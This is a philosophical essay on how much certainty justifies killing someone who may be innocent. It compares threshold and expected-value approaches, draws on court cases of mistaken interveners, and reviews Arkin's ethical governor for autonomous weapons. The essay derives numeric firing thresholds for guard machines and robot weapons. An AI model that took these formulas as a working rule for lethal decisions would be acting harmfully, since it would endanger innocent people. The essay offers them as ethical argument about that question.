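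The absolutist could instead say that the first shot uses up most of the acceptable risk, which makes the second shot wrong. Huemer replies with an example of courts that convict only when the chance of innocence is less than a thousandth of the threshold. With a threshold of 5%, that means less than 0.005%, which is far stricter than any real court. Yet a million convictions close to that limit would include about fifty innocent people. The total risk of convicting at least one innocent person would be practically 100%, so the absolutist would have to abolish the courts.

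It is also unclear whose risks she should add together. If everyone's risks count, each conviction by any jury makes the next one harder to justify. If only the agent's own risks count, a jury that has already convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence might need 99% certainty in its next case, while a new jury would need only 95%. A guard machine that had fired once would need better evidence the next time, and its owner could relax the standard by buying a new machine. If a thousand machines run the same software, someone would have to decide whether they count as one agent or a thousand.

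### Rights belong to one person at a time

In 2008, Aboodi, Borer and Enoch replied to Smith and Jackson by asking who could complain about the 7.84% risk. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they propose applying the threshold to the risk of violating each person's rights, not to the rifleman's total risk of violating anyone's rights. Each skier has a 4% chance of being killed while innocent, which is below the threshold, so the rifleman may shoot both, with one bullet or two. The courts may also stay open, since they impose only a small risk of unjust punishment on any given person.

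This seems right about the skiers. If I am one of them, another skier on a different path gives me no extra objection to being shot. But Huemer finds two problems with the view. The smaller is that risks to the same person still add up. If a court is considering two unrelated charges against one defendant, with a 4% chance that he is innocent of each, it may punish him for either but apparently not for both.

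More importantly, the proposal doesn't account for how many people are at risk. Huemer imagines Joe, a soldier in a just war, who has three ways to end it. Each would save many times more lives than it would take. In this example, the threshold is 10%, and killing non-combatants violates their rights.

| What Joe can do | Highest risk to any one innocent person | Average number of innocent people killed |
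|---|---|---|
| Shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being a non-combatant | 10.1% | 0.101 |
| Bomb a building with 500 people in it, who are all non-combatants (10% chance) or all combatants (90%) | 10% | 50 |
| Have a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy its million innocent inhabitants | 10% | 1,000,000 |

Under the proposal, Joe may not shoot the brother, because that risk is just over the limit, but he may destroy the city. The inhabitants of the chosen city face certain death once the computer has chosen, but Joe acts before then, when nobody's risk exceeds 10%. This ranking is unacceptable. The proposal explains why one skier's rights don't depend on how many other skiers there are, but it can't be a complete account of risking innocent lives.

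Lee-Stronach proves that if a theory absolutely forbids some risky acts and permits others, based on the act alone and not on what else the agent could do, it must sometimes treat morally equivalent acts differently, as in the case of one bullet and two. Other kinds of absolutism can avoid this, but only by adopting unorthodox rules for choosing under risk. The case of the two skiers therefore refutes only the simple version of absolutism that a programmer would be most likely to write.

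### Where a threshold of one half comes from

Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, tries to answer the complaint about arbitrariness by deriving a threshold from a principle of rational choice. (Deontologists hold that some acts are wrong even when they would prevent more acts of the same kind.) One option *stochastically dominates* another if it is at least as likely to reach each level of value and more likely to reach some level. Suppose you can choose between a ticket that pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads and one that pays $2 if it lands tails. Each has an even chance of paying at least $1, but only the tails ticket can pay $2. The tails ticket will do worse if the coin lands heads, but it is very hard to think of a reason to choose the other one.

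In Tarsney's main example, someone has tickets to a game but may have promised his friend Petunia that he would help paint her house at the same time. On a scale that measures how strong the reasons for a choice are, not how pleasant the result is, the game is worth 20 and painting is worth 5. Breaking a promise is worse than anything on this scale, and keeping one is better than anything on it. Suppose the probability that he promised is one half. The table gives the probability that each option turns out at least as well as each possible result.

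| At least as good as | Painting | Going to the game |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking a promise | 1 | 1 |
| Painting when he had made no promise (5) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Seeing the game when he had made no promise (20) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Keeping a promise | 0.5 | 0 |

Painting is at least as good in every row and better in two, so he ought to paint. If the chance that he promised falls to 49%, the game has a 51% chance of an outcome worth at least 20, while painting has only a 49% chance, so painting no longer dominates and he may go to the game.

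The result depends on several assumptions, including that he is certain about everything except the promise. If he thinks there is a one-in-three chance that his team will lose and make him miserable, the threshold drops from 50% to 40%. Tarsney says that the threshold can come arbitrarily close to zero with enough uncertainty about what else affects the value of the options.

The derivation also assumes that breaking a promise is worse than any ordinary evil and that keeping one is better than any ordinary good. In the skier case, the second assumption requires the reasons for sparing an innocent skier to be stronger than the reasons for stopping a murderer and saving ten people. If they are weaker, shooting always has some chance of being the best-supported choice on the scale, and sparing the skier has none. Sparing him then dominates only if he is certainly innocent, so there is no threshold.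 If stopping a murderer is an equally absolute duty, the rifleman must do whatever is more likely to be right, so he would be required to shoot a skier with a 49% chance of innocence.

Tarsney admits that the threshold he derives, one half, seems much too lax for serious prohibitions. A judge shouldn't punish someone who has a 49% chance of being innocent just because that chance is below one half. Tarsney therefore treats the threshold as a minimum and leaves room for other principles that require more caution. This conclusion is modest, since hardly anyone thought that we may kill people who are probably innocent.

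For the two skiers, Tarsney suggests counting choices instead of bullets. A marksman who can hit the skiers separately or together faces two choices, each with a 4% risk, even if he carries out both with one bullet. But if he can only hit both or neither, he faces one choice with a 7.84% risk. So he may kill both with one bullet only if he could also have shot them separately. Tarsney accepts that this is very counterintuitive. A drone with one large bomb would need better evidence than a drone with two small ones to kill the same two people.

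### Weighing the risk instead

Huemer would avoid all this by giving up absolutism. Suppose that killing an innocent person is as bad as letting *W* people die, where *W* may be very large. Then a probability *p* of killing an innocent person is as bad as letting *p* × *W* people die. Shooting the skier saves ten people, so the rifleman may shoot if *p* × *W* is less than 10. If *W* is 100, he may shoot when the chance that the skier is innocent is below 10%. If *W* is 1,000, it must be below 1%. If the avalanche would kill only one person, these limits fall to 1% and 0.1%.

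There is still a cut-off in each case, but it depends on how much is at stake and on *W*, how bad it is to kill an innocent person. Somebody has to choose *W*, and it may have no precise value, but people can argue about it by asking how many lives would have to be saved to justify killing someone who is certainly innocent. The problem of combined risks also disappears. Shooting both skiers has an expected harm of 0.08 × *W* and saves twenty people, both twice the figures for shooting one.

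Lazar (2018), in *In dubious battle*, also prefers this general approach. He considers a threshold for killing like the criminal standard of proof beyond a reasonable doubt, and concludes that it faces insurmountable obstacles. He thinks decision theory, which assigns values and probabilities to the possible results of an act, is much more promising.

Many deontologists distrust decision theory because it seems to trade some people's rights for other people's benefit. *Duty and Doubt*, by Lazar, replies that decision theory's numbers need only measure the strength of moral reasons, so a duty not to kill can count for much more than a duty to save. Lazar rejects one standard argument for maximizing expected value, that it produces the best results in the long run, because deontologists don't think good results elsewhere justify wronging someone now. He adds that engineers already base artificial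 agents on probability and decision theory, and warns that if nobody works out a deontological version, future AI agents will all be consequentialists, who judge acts only by their results.

An absolutist can use a version of this method by capping the value of saving lives. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, saving any number of people is worth at most 100, while killing an innocent person is worth −1,000. It is then always wrong to kill someone who is certainly innocent, but killing someone who has up to a 10% chance of being innocent can be acceptable if enough lives are at stake.

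However, the ceiling brings back a form of the problem with multiple skiers. Suppose three skiers each threaten ten people, and each has a 4% chance of being innocent. Shooting one has an expected disvalue of 0.04 × 1,000 = 40, which saving ten people might well justify. Shooting all three has an expected disvalue of 120, but saving thirty people can't be worth more than 100. The third group of ten would have to die because the rifleman had already rescued the other two.

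Tarsney worries instead that the whole approach gives up most of what is distinctive about deontology. The encyclopedia reports a related worry. Suppose someone recklessly endangers you, but by luck you aren't harmed. Standard decision theory treats this outcome like one in which you were never in danger. Yet you may think the reckless person wronged you, and it seems odd for a theory of rights to have no place for that complaint.

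### Is a killing worse if the victim was probably innocent?

In *Risky Killing*, Lazar (2017) argues that risk makes a moral difference even when the harm occurs. Allie, a demolition worker, hears on the radio that a sniper in the building she is about to destroy is shooting people at a rally. Through a telescope she sees a man who seems to be aiming a rifle at the crowd. She is 99% sure that he is the sniper, so she blows up the building. The man was Bruce, who was holding a camera with a long lens. In another version, the radio doesn't say where the shots are coming from and Allie has no telescope. She thinks there is only a 20% chance that the man is the sniper, but she blows up the building anyway.

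Allie kills Bruce, who is innocent, in both versions. On a purely fact-relative view, she violates the same right in the same way each time, though she may be more to blame in the second version. Lazar thinks that what she does to Bruce is itself worse when she believes he is probably innocent.

One reason is disrespect. Lazar infers how much a person values other people's lives from the risks she is willing to take. If Allie demolishes a building for profit when there is an 80% chance that it contains an innocent person, she values not killing that person at no more than 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times the profit. If the chance is 1%, she may value it at up to 100 times the profit.

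The other reason is security. Lazar thinks we have an interest in not depending on luck to avoid wrongful harm. If Allie goes ahead when Bruce has an 80% chance of being innocent, she shows that she would also go ahead in any similar case where that chance was lower, so Bruce was safe from her only in situations where he was more likely to be innocent.

This second argument fits machines better. A machine may have no attitude toward Bruce that could be disrespectful, but if its designer sets the limit at 20%, everyone who passes the machine risks being killed whenever their chance of innocence seems lower than that.

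Lazar also thinks that the wrongness of killing an innocent person rises faster and faster as innocence becomes more likely. If so, *W* is not a constant, and a designer could make the penalty climb steeply with the probability of innocence instead of jumping at a threshold. This would keep much of the caution that attracts people to thresholds without treating 4.9% and 5.1% as completely different.

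Lazar's claim is difficult to use this way because it concerns the risk that an act will kill *some* innocent person, and he says he has not settled whether it should instead concern the risk to the particular victim. If it concerns the risk of killing some innocent person, the number of bullets matters again, because an innocent skier suffers a graver wrong when he and another skier die from one bullet (a 7.84% risk) than when each dies from his own (a 4% risk). For this purpose, it seems better to look at the risk to each victim.

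Lazar also judges a sane agent by the probability she sincerely assigns rather than the one her evidence supports. On his view, if Allie kills someone after honestly mistaking a human cry in central London for the call of a bushbaby, a small primate, the killing is less wrong than if she had recognized the cry. This is a bad standard for machines. A machine whose faulty classifier gave a 1% chance of innocence when the evidence supported 80% would seem to wrong its victims less than an accurate one that fired at the same people. Its designers should be judged by the 80% figure.

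### Ninety attackers in a crowd of a hundred

An example from Van der Vossen suggests that the source of a 4% chance of innocence matters, which the discussion so far has ignored. Suppose Annie knows that there is a 90% chance that Vince is liable to be killed, and that this is enough to justify killing him. In a second case, she faces a hundred people and knows that ninety of them are about to kill five innocent people and the other ten are innocent, but she can't tell them apart. Van der Vossen thinks that she clearly may not pick one at random and kill him. The chance of killing an attacker is 90% in both cases, so the expected value is the same. He therefore doesn't equate Annie's best bet with the option that has the highest expected value.

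The two cases need to match in other respects. If the ninety are acting together, killing one of them might save nobody. So suppose that each of the ninety is about to kill a different group of five people, and that Vince, if he is an attacker, is also about to kill five. Either shot then saves 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 people on average and has a 10% chance of killing someone innocent.

Perhaps neither shot is justified. If *W* is 100, the expected harm is 10, which is more than 4.5. The crowd may seem worse only because we can picture the ten innocent people in it, while a 10% doubt about Vince is easy to ignore. But if Annie shot a hundred people on evidence as good as she has about Vince, she would also kill ten innocent people on average. Assuming the cases are independent, the chance that all hundred were attackers is 0.9^100, or about one in 38,000.

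Even so, firing at random into a crowd of a thousand with only one innocent person in it would be disturbing, though the calculation would now permit it. This raises the question of whether statistics about a group can ever make one of its members liable. On the fact-relative view they can't, because no evidence makes anyone liable. That view leaves open whether statistics can permit someone to act as if a person were liable. On van der Vossen's theory, the answer also affects whether the person is liable.

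Van der Vossen can treat the crowd differently because his theory makes liability depend on what Annie is justified in *believing*. If the 90% figure justified the belief that one member of the crowd was an attacker, it would justify the same belief about all hundred, even though she knows that ten are not. But she would be in nearly the same position after meeting a hundred people like Vince. Van der Vossen would have to explain what justifies her belief about each of them, since the 90% figure alone can't.

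The best argument for treating the two kinds of evidence alike is that individual evidence depends on statistics too. A witness or a telescope is worth relying on only because it is usually right. This is particularly clear with a machine. If its software reports a 90% chance that the person in view is an attacker, and the figure is accurate, then about ninety of every hundred people who produce that reading are attackers. Those hundred people are a crowd like Annie's, except that they don't stand in the same place. (How accurate such figures are in practice is another matter.)

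Even the probability that a single person is an attacker depends on how common attackers are. Suppose a detector correctly classifies 90% of attackers and 90% of harmless people. If half the people it examines are attackers, someone it flags has a 90% chance of being one. If only one in a hundred is, the chance is about 8%. Someone who refused to consider statistics about groups could not tell which probability applied. People would also die because of that refusal, since each attacker in van der Vossen's crowd will kill five people.

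On the other side, liability is supposed to come from a person's own conduct. An innocent man in the crowd has done nothing that looks like an attack, and no amount of care would have lowered the 90% probability against him, because it depends entirely on what other people are doing. If Annie instead sees someone raise what looks like a rifle, her evidence at least concerns something he did and might have avoided doing. Anyone who wants people to have control over whether they lose their rights has a strong reason to care about this difference.

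Vince's case blurs the distinction, because the evidence against him lies somewhere between a raised rifle and mere membership in a crowd. He could hardly have avoided resembling his brother, and his face would look the same whether or not he meant any harm. But the police description connects him to one particular murderer, and it would not fit most innocent people who knocked on the door.

Bolinger argues in *The Moral Grounds of Reasonably Mistaken Self-Defense* that some defensive mistakes are unreasonable even though the defender followed her best evidence, because people are entitled to a fair distribution of the risk of unjust harm. What counts as fair depends partly on a social norm about which signals indicate a threat. If defenders act on group statistics, harmless members of the group bear a greater risk than everyone else and can do little to reduce it by behaving harmlessly.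 If defenders respond to recognized signals of an attack, most people can protect themselves by not giving those signals. This depends on which signals the norm recognizes, since a norm that treated a style of clothing as a threat would be no fairer than acting on group statistics.

Another objection is that a high probability doesn't always entitle someone to draw a conclusion. Bolinger's *The rational impermissibility of accepting (some) racial generalizations* discusses the inference that a man at a school is a janitor because most people there with his national background are. Bolinger argues that even if the conclusion is very probable, accepting it can be irrational when a mistake would be so bad that the evidence doesn't adequately rule out the alternative. Few mistakes are worse than killing an innocent person. This explains why 90% isn't enough for Annie, though it doesn't show that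 individual evidence with the same 10% doubt would be any better.

The arguments about control and fairness seem too strong to dismiss, but they don't require anyone to ignore statistics.

They require some evidence about what this particular person is doing before statistics about his group can count against him. There is no such evidence about anyone in van der Vossen's crowd, but the skier is visibly about to start the avalanche. If Annie also knew that ninety of the hundred skiers on the mountain that day were hired killers, that figure would affect only how likely it is that this skier means to start it. Shooting him would save ten people whether or not he does. That makes the shot easier to defend than one fired at random into a crowd, though an oblivious skier could still object that he would have had a better chance of surviving if fewer of the other skiers had been killers.

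## Interveners who struck the wrong person

The rifleman on the mountain knows that the skier will start the avalanche, but someone who comes across a street fight may see only its last few seconds and have to guess who is attacking whom. A passer-by in New York, a commuter in London and a police officer in Colorado all guessed wrong, and each was judged by a different legal standard. A fourth case, from Salt Lake City, has not yet gone to trial.

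### Standing in another person's shoes

Two New York detectives in plain clothes, Driscoll and Murphy, saw a man called McGriff arguing with a motorist on West 54th Street. McGriff refused to leave the roadway and a crowd gathered, so Driscoll identified himself and arrested him. McGriff resisted. Gerald Young came out of the crowd and punched Murphy in the head. In the struggle, Young fell on Driscoll and injured Driscoll's kneecap. Young testified that he had seen two white men, aged about 45 or 50, pulling at a black youth of about 18, who was crying and had nearly lost his trousers. Young didn't know McGriff or how the struggle had begun, and he didn't ask anyone before he intervened.

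In *People v. Young* (1962), the New York Court of Appeals held by five votes to two that Young was guilty of assault even if his mistake was reasonable. It followed what was then the majority rule in the United States, that anyone who goes to another person's aid does so "at his own peril". Lawyers say that the intervener stands in the shoes of the person defended. Young could use force to defend McGriff only if McGriff could lawfully have used it himself, and McGriff had no right to resist a lawful arrest.

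The majority said only that a more lenient rule "would not be conducive to an orderly society". The concern is understandable, because police officers use force in public every day and much of it looks bad to people who arrive late. Punishing interveners for their mistakes gives them a reason to ask first, but it also punishes those who did ask and got a misleading answer.

Judge Froessel, dissenting, pointed out that if Young had killed Murphy, he could have argued that his mistake was reasonable, but because he only punched him, he couldn't. New York law already protected someone who killed to defend another person, even by mistake, as long as the mistake was reasonable. In an earlier case, a man who saw his brother fighting two others had stabbed one of them to death, and the court said the jury must judge him by the situation as he saw it. Froessel would not have acquitted Young outright,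 but would have sent the case back for a lower court to decide whether his mistake was reasonable.

### Honest belief

English judges went much further towards Young's position two decades later, in the Court of Appeal's *R v Williams (Gladstone)* (1983). A man called Mason saw a youth seize a woman's handbag. Mason caught the youth, lost his grip, caught him again, knocked him down and twisted his arm behind his back. Mason said he meant to hand him over to the police. The youth tried to break free and shouted for help.

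Gladstone Williams saw only the end of this. By his own account, he was on a bus home from work when he saw Mason dragging the youth along and hitting him repeatedly. He got off, asked Mason what he was doing, and punched him to stop the beating. Mason suffered loosened teeth and bleeding gums. Mason said he told Williams that he was a police officer and was arresting the youth for mugging. He was not an officer, contrary to a published case note attached to a later decision, and he had no warrant card to show when someone asked for it.

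If Mason's account is right, asking for the card was a sensible check that produced misleading evidence. It exposed his lie about being an officer, which cast doubt on his true statements about the mugging.

The trial judge told the jury that Williams had a defense only if he had reasonable grounds for his belief. The jury convicted him, but the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction. According to the case summary *R v Gladstone Williams (1984) 78 Cr. App. R. 276*, Lord Lane held that the reasonableness of a belief matters only as evidence of whether the defendant held it. A jury may find a belief so absurd that they conclude he is lying. But if he did hold it, they must judge him on the facts as he believed them to be, and the prosecution must disprove a genuine mistake.

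Section 76 of the *Criminal Justice and Immigration Act 2008* now states this rule for England and Wales, with two limits. A defendant can't rely on a mistake he made because he was voluntarily drunk, and the force must be proportionate to the danger he believed in (householders facing intruders have more latitude). So Williams could rely on his own view of what Mason was doing, but the court would decide how much force that justified.

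In *Beckford v The Queen*, a 1987 appeal to the Privy Council that applied the same rule, Lord Griffiths said that English experience had not borne out the worry that defendants would falsely claim to have thought they saw an attack.

A more serious objection is that a stranger who is quicker to see attacks where there are none can hit more people without committing a crime. A man who sincerely but foolishly mistakes every arrest for a beating has a complete defense each time, even though the people he hits did nothing to deserve it.

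### Reasonable belief

Froessel wanted a rule between these, one that protects a mistaken intervener if the mistake was reasonable. Colorado applies that rule. The district attorney's decision letter, *CIRT 21-05, the shooting of Mr. John Hurley* (King, 2021), shows how it works when the evidence is bad and time is short.

On June 21, 2021, Ronald Troyke, dressed in black and carrying an AR-15 rifle, murdered a police officer, Gordon Beesley, in the shopping district of Olde Town Arvada. Johnny Hurley, who was shopping nearby and had a permit to carry a concealed handgun, shot and killed Troyke. As CPR News (2021) reported, he then went over and picked up Troyke's rifle. The letter gives the times:

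| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 13:35:19 | Troyke murders Beesley |
| 13:35:35 | Troyke shoots out the windows of parked police trucks |
| 13:36:20 | Hurley kills Troyke |
| 13:37:26 | Officer Kraig Brownlow shoots Hurley |

Brownlow was with two colleagues behind the door of a small police office. He had watched a man in black walk toward the busy square with a rifle, lost sight of him behind some trees, and then heard more shots. A man in a red shirt stepped into view about 40 yards away, holding a rifle and a handgun, and seemed to be reloading or fixing the rifle. Brownlow took him for a second gunman. He opened the door, noted the brick wall behind the man, and fired three times. King's account mentions no warning.

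While the man in black was out of sight, Brownlow heard shots and took them as further evidence of a massacre. Hurley had fired them, and they had ended it. Similarly, in London, the youth was calling for help because Mason had caught him. A successful defender tends to look like an attacker, because whoever has just won a fight is usually on top or holding the weapon. Someone who arrives late should therefore infer less from either fact than seems natural.

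Under Colorado law, an officer may use deadly force if he believes that someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, has objectively reasonable grounds for believing it, and reasonably believes that lesser force would not be enough. King found that Brownlow met all three conditions and brought no charges. She called Hurley's acts "nothing short of heroic", and held that it made no legal difference that he was not trying to hurt anyone. (Whether Brownlow wronged him is a separate question, which the finding doesn't settle.)

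The hardest part of such a test is deciding which evidence to count. The police office had a screen showing camera footage of the square and the alley, but the officers did not look at it when they heard the first bangs. King doesn't say whether the footage would have shown Hurley shooting Troyke, and by then Brownlow had good reason to stay at the door. King judged him by the facts as they appeared to him. But evidence that someone could have seen by turning his head seems relevant to whether his belief was reasonable, as does the fact that Young asked nobody what was going on.

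### A third shot in Salt Lake City

On June 14, 2025, an estimated 10,000 people joined a "No Kings" protest in Salt Lake City. Matthew Alder, an armed volunteer on the event's safety team, saw Arturo Gamboa with an AR-15. Alder told police that Gamboa had readied the rifle to fire, was moving toward the crowd and did not stop when Alder yelled at him, according to *Lawyer for armed volunteer charged in No Kings killing* (Knox, 2026). Alder thought Gamboa was about to empty the magazine into the crowd.

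Alder fired three shots. He wounded Gamboa, and prosecutors say the third shot killed Afa Ah Loo, a fashion designer who was filming the protesters. Gamboa never fired, and has said his rifle was unloaded. The district attorney, Sim Gill, declined to charge Gamboa because Utah allows people to carry rifles openly at protests.

Gill charged Alder with manslaughter in December 2025, but only for the third shot. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Safety volunteer charged in the fatal shooting of a Utah No Kings protester* (2025), Gill accepted that Alder had a right to use lethal force against a perceived threat, but said firing over people's heads at a large gathering was reckless.

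On October 13, 2026, a judge ordered Alder to stand trial. KSL's *Man ordered to stand trial for shooting, killing of peaceful protester* reports evidence from the hearing that Ah Loo was about 160 feet from Alder and that three or four people stood between Alder and Gamboa. Alder has pleaded not guilty. His lawyer argues that a bullet aimed at Gamboa may have ricocheted, but a police firearms expert thought this unlikely because the bullet was nearly undamaged. The lawyer also says the defense will claim self-defense later. The judge had to draw every inference in the state's favor at this stage, so the order is weak evidence of how the trial will end.

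The prosecution's theory differs for the two men Alder hit. Gamboa looked like an attacker, so a reasonable mistake about him could protect Alder. Nobody had any evidence against Ah Loo, so he kept his rights even under van der Vossen's theory, on which misleading evidence can make an innocent person liable. Only a lesser-evil justification could therefore permit a shot that was likely to hit him.

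### The three standards and the three senses of "ought"

The table compares how each person would fare under all three rules. Actual outcomes are in italics, and Alder's row covers only his shots at Gamboa.

| | In the other person's shoes | Reasonable belief | Honest belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | *Guilty* | Open; the dissenters wanted a lower court to decide | Not guilty, if sincere |
| Williams | Guilty, unless Mason used too much force | The jury convicted him under this test | *Conviction quashed* |
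| Brownlow | No defense | *No charge* | Defense |
| Alder | No defense, if Gamboa meant no harm | Prosecutors accept that he could respond to a perceived threat | Defense, if sincere |

The rule that an intervener stands in another's shoes comes closest to the fact-relative sense of "ought", since nothing Young saw or believed could help him. But a philosopher who thinks Young acted wrongly in that sense would normally add that he had an excuse, and the court refused him that as well. The rule can also make an intervener's defense depend on someone else's mistakes. If McGriff had reasonably taken the detectives for muggers, he might have had a defense, and Young's would then have depended on what McGriff knew, which Young had no way of telling.

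The English rule is belief-relative about the facts, but the court decides how much force those facts would justify. Colorado's rule is both evidence-relative and belief-relative, because the officer must have good grounds for a belief and must actually hold it. An officer who shot Hurley out of spite, without thinking him dangerous, would fail the test even with all the evidence Brownlow had.

The reasonable-belief rule is the most useful starting point for someone designing a guard machine, although the machine may need to meet a stricter version. The shoes rule gives the designer nothing to program, and the honest-belief rule would excuse any faulty classifier. The designer would still have to express "reasonable" as a number for the machine to use.

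### Choosing between two fighters

Suppose that two people, A and B, are fighting, and that exactly one of them is an innocent defender. An intervener can shoot A or wait. Three quantities matter:

- *p* is the probability that A is the attacker.
- *q* is the probability that the defender will die if nobody steps in.
- *w* is how many times worse it is to kill an innocent person than to let one die. (This is the *W* of the skier case.)

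Leave the attacker's own death out of the count, and assume that a shot always kills the person it hits and ends the fight. If A is the attacker, shooting A costs nothing. If A is the defender, it costs *w*. The expected cost of shooting is therefore (1 − *p*) × *w*, and the expected cost of waiting is *q*. Shooting is better when

(1 − *p*) × *w* < *q*, which means *p* > 1 − *q*/*w*.

If *w* is 3 and the defender has a 50% chance of dying without help, *p* must exceed 1 − 0.5/3, or about 0.83. If the chance of dying is 90%, *p* only has to exceed 0.70.

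| *w* | Required *p* when *q* = 0.5 | Required *p* when *q* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.995 | 0.991 |

Once *w* is large, the choice of *w* matters far more than the danger to the defender. If *w* is less than twice *q*, the required probability falls below one half, so an intervener with no idea which of the two people is the attacker would do better to shoot one at random than to wait. Anyone who finds that unacceptable has to set *w* at 2 or more when the defender will certainly die (*q* = 1).

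The simple formula holds only if the defender is in equal danger whichever fighter that is, which isn't true in the warehouse. Doyle is on top with the knife, so if she is the watchman, she is winning and needs no help. Waiting leads to the defender's death only if the defender is Marsh, which has probability *p*. Shooting Doyle is then better when (1 − *p*) × *w* < *p*, or *p* > *w*/(*w* + 1). If *w* is 3, the machine should fire only when *p* is above 0.75, whereas the simple formula with *q* = 1 would allow it above 0.67. The simple formula's threshold is lower because it counts an innocent Doyle as someone who would have died anyway.

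Arvada also differs because, if Hurley was harmless, there was nobody left to save. Suppose that a second gunman would have killed *N* people on average. Waiting would then lead to *p* × *N* expected deaths, so shooting is better when *p* > *w*/(*w* + *N*). If *w* is 3 and *N* is 10, the threshold is 0.23, and the calculation can favor shooting a man who is probably innocent. If *w* is 100, the threshold rises to 0.91. Brownlow could hardly have worked this out in a doorway, but his department could have asked beforehand how often a second armed person at a shooting is an accomplice and how often he is someone like Hurley. King gives no estimate of either frequency.

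### Restraining both

Suppose the intervener can restrain both fighters, perhaps by pulling them apart or using the shock weapon from the warehouse. Restraint has an expected harm, *c*, on the same scale as *q*. Say there is a 5% chance that the restraint fails and the defender dies, and a 1% chance that the restraint itself kills the defender, which counts three times when *w* is 3. Say it also causes an injury about as bad as a 2% chance of death. Then *c* = 0.05 + 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.10.

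Restraint is better than waiting when *c* < *q*, and better than shooting A when *p* < 1 − *c*/*w*. The table uses *q* = 0.5 and *w* = 3. With these figures, restraint is better than shooting A until *p* reaches about 0.97.

| *p* | Cost of shooting A | Cost of waiting | Cost of restraining both | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 | Restrain |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 | Restrain |
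| 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.10 | Restrain |
| 0.98 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.10 | Shoot |

An intervener who is 90% certain should shoot if they have only a gun, but not if they could also restrain both people. Raising *q* to 0.9 wouldn't change this, because the danger of doing nothing doesn't justify shooting when there is a better option. The certainty required for lethal force therefore depends on the intervener's other options, so a designer who leaves out the shock weapon makes more killings look justified.

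The same comparison applies to pausing to ask a question or look again. If a few seconds' delay would reveal who the attacker is and raise the defender's risk of death by only 5 percentage points, *c* is 0.05. Young could have asked someone in the crowd at very little risk to McGriff. Brownlow's delay would have been much more dangerous if Hurley had been a gunman, because the office door would not have stopped a rifle round.

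### What the formula leaves out

Leaving the attacker's death out of the count is a large assumption. In the last row of the table, the intervener should kill someone to avoid an expected harm of 0.10, most of which is a small chance that restraint goes wrong, even though a person is liable only to necessary harm. If killing the attacker counts a quarter as much as letting an innocent person die, the required *p* rises from 0.83 to 0.91 when *q* = 0.5, *w* = 3 and there is no way to restrain anyone. If it counts half as much, shooting never beats waiting, however sure the intervener is.

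The calculation also leaves out bystanders. If a shot has a separate probability *b* of killing a bystander, the required *p* rises by *b*. With *q* = 0.5 and *w* = 3, a 10% risk raises the required *p* to 0.93, and a risk above about 17% rules out the shot even when A is certainly the attacker. Alder thought that many lives were at stake, which would justify a greater risk, but *b* can also change from one shot to the next. The prosecutor at his hearing argued that each shot should be a conscious decision.

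The formula also requires one innocent fighter and one guilty one, and neither street fight fits. McGriff was resisting detectives who were making a lawful arrest. In London, the youth had robbed a woman, but if Williams described the beating accurately, Mason may have been using far more force than an arrest required. Williams could then have been right to stop Mason even though he was wrong to think the youth was innocent. Separating the two and holding the youth for the police would have dealt with both the robbery and any excessive force.

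Finally, an intervener changes what the next person sees. Hurley was right about Troyke, and his shot was excellent by the formula, but sixty-six seconds later he was holding the rifle and could himself be mistaken for the attacker.

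## A robot weapon with no life of its own to protect

If Hurley had really been a second gunman, Brownlow could have been killed while he waited. A robot in the same doorway would have had no life to lose, and it could have gone outside for a closer look. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thought this difference could help make robot weapons safer for innocent people than human soldiers are.

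### The ethical governor

Between about 2007 and 2009, Arkin and his colleagues designed a piece of software that they called an ethical governor, after the device that kept James Watt's steam engines running safely. It comes between the program that proposes an attack and the hardware that would carry it out. According to Route Fifty's *The ethics of robot warriors* (2008), Arkin started from the set of all the lethal responses an autonomous robot could make, then added constraints based on the Geneva Conventions. The governor processes each proposed attack in roughly five steps:

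1. The robot's perception software gives the target a class, such as "combatant", and a number for how certain the classification is.
2. The governor compares this number with a threshold that people set before the mission. If the number is too low, the robot may not attack, though it can move to get a better view.
3. The governor goes through a list of prohibitions taken from the law of war and the mission's rules of engagement. A single violation blocks the attack.
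4. It looks for an obligation, meaning an instruction that requires the robot to attack this kind of target. If there is none, the robot holds its fire even though nothing forbids the attack.
5. It searches the available weapons and firing positions for the combination that would do the least harm to others. If that harm is still too great for the importance of the target, it blocks the attack.

The fourth step is stricter than the law, which also permits some attacks that soldiers don't have to make. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) says that explicit obligations make it easier to establish who is responsible for a death. Before a mission, the operator must read each obligation and tick a box to accept it. The robot can never override a prohibition, but a human commander can if they accept responsibility for doing so.

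The team tried the governor on a simulated drone. In one test, the governor blocked an attack on enemy soldiers at a funeral because the cemetery counted as a protected cultural site. In another, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. The governor chose a release point for the bomb that spared both buildings but might have killed whoever was in the taxi.

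In both tests the drone had already identified the enemy correctly, so neither resembled the warehouse. The designers openly assumed that future sensors would identify people reliably and measure their own uncertainty. The governor handles doubtful identifications only through the threshold in step 2, so it has the weaknesses of the threshold view. Mission planners can set a different threshold for each mission and class of target, but within a mission the threshold doesn't depend on how many lives an attack would save.

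In a paper published by the United Nations disarmament office, UNODA (2017), Arkin describes a later, non-military version of the governor for people with early-stage Parkinson's disease and their caregivers. If the relationship between them starts to go wrong, a small humanoid robot intervenes, following rules from occupational therapy manuals. Arkin thought then that ethical software of this kind was probably still a decade or two away from use in war. But Heller reports in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that by 2023 armed forces had already attacked targets in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh using weapons with a fully autonomous mode, which can choose their own targets.

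### Holding fire

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin gives six reasons why robots might eventually behave better than soldiers. The first is that robots don't need to protect themselves when they are unsure who someone is, so they don't need to shoot before finding out. He defends the general hypothesis in his book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*.

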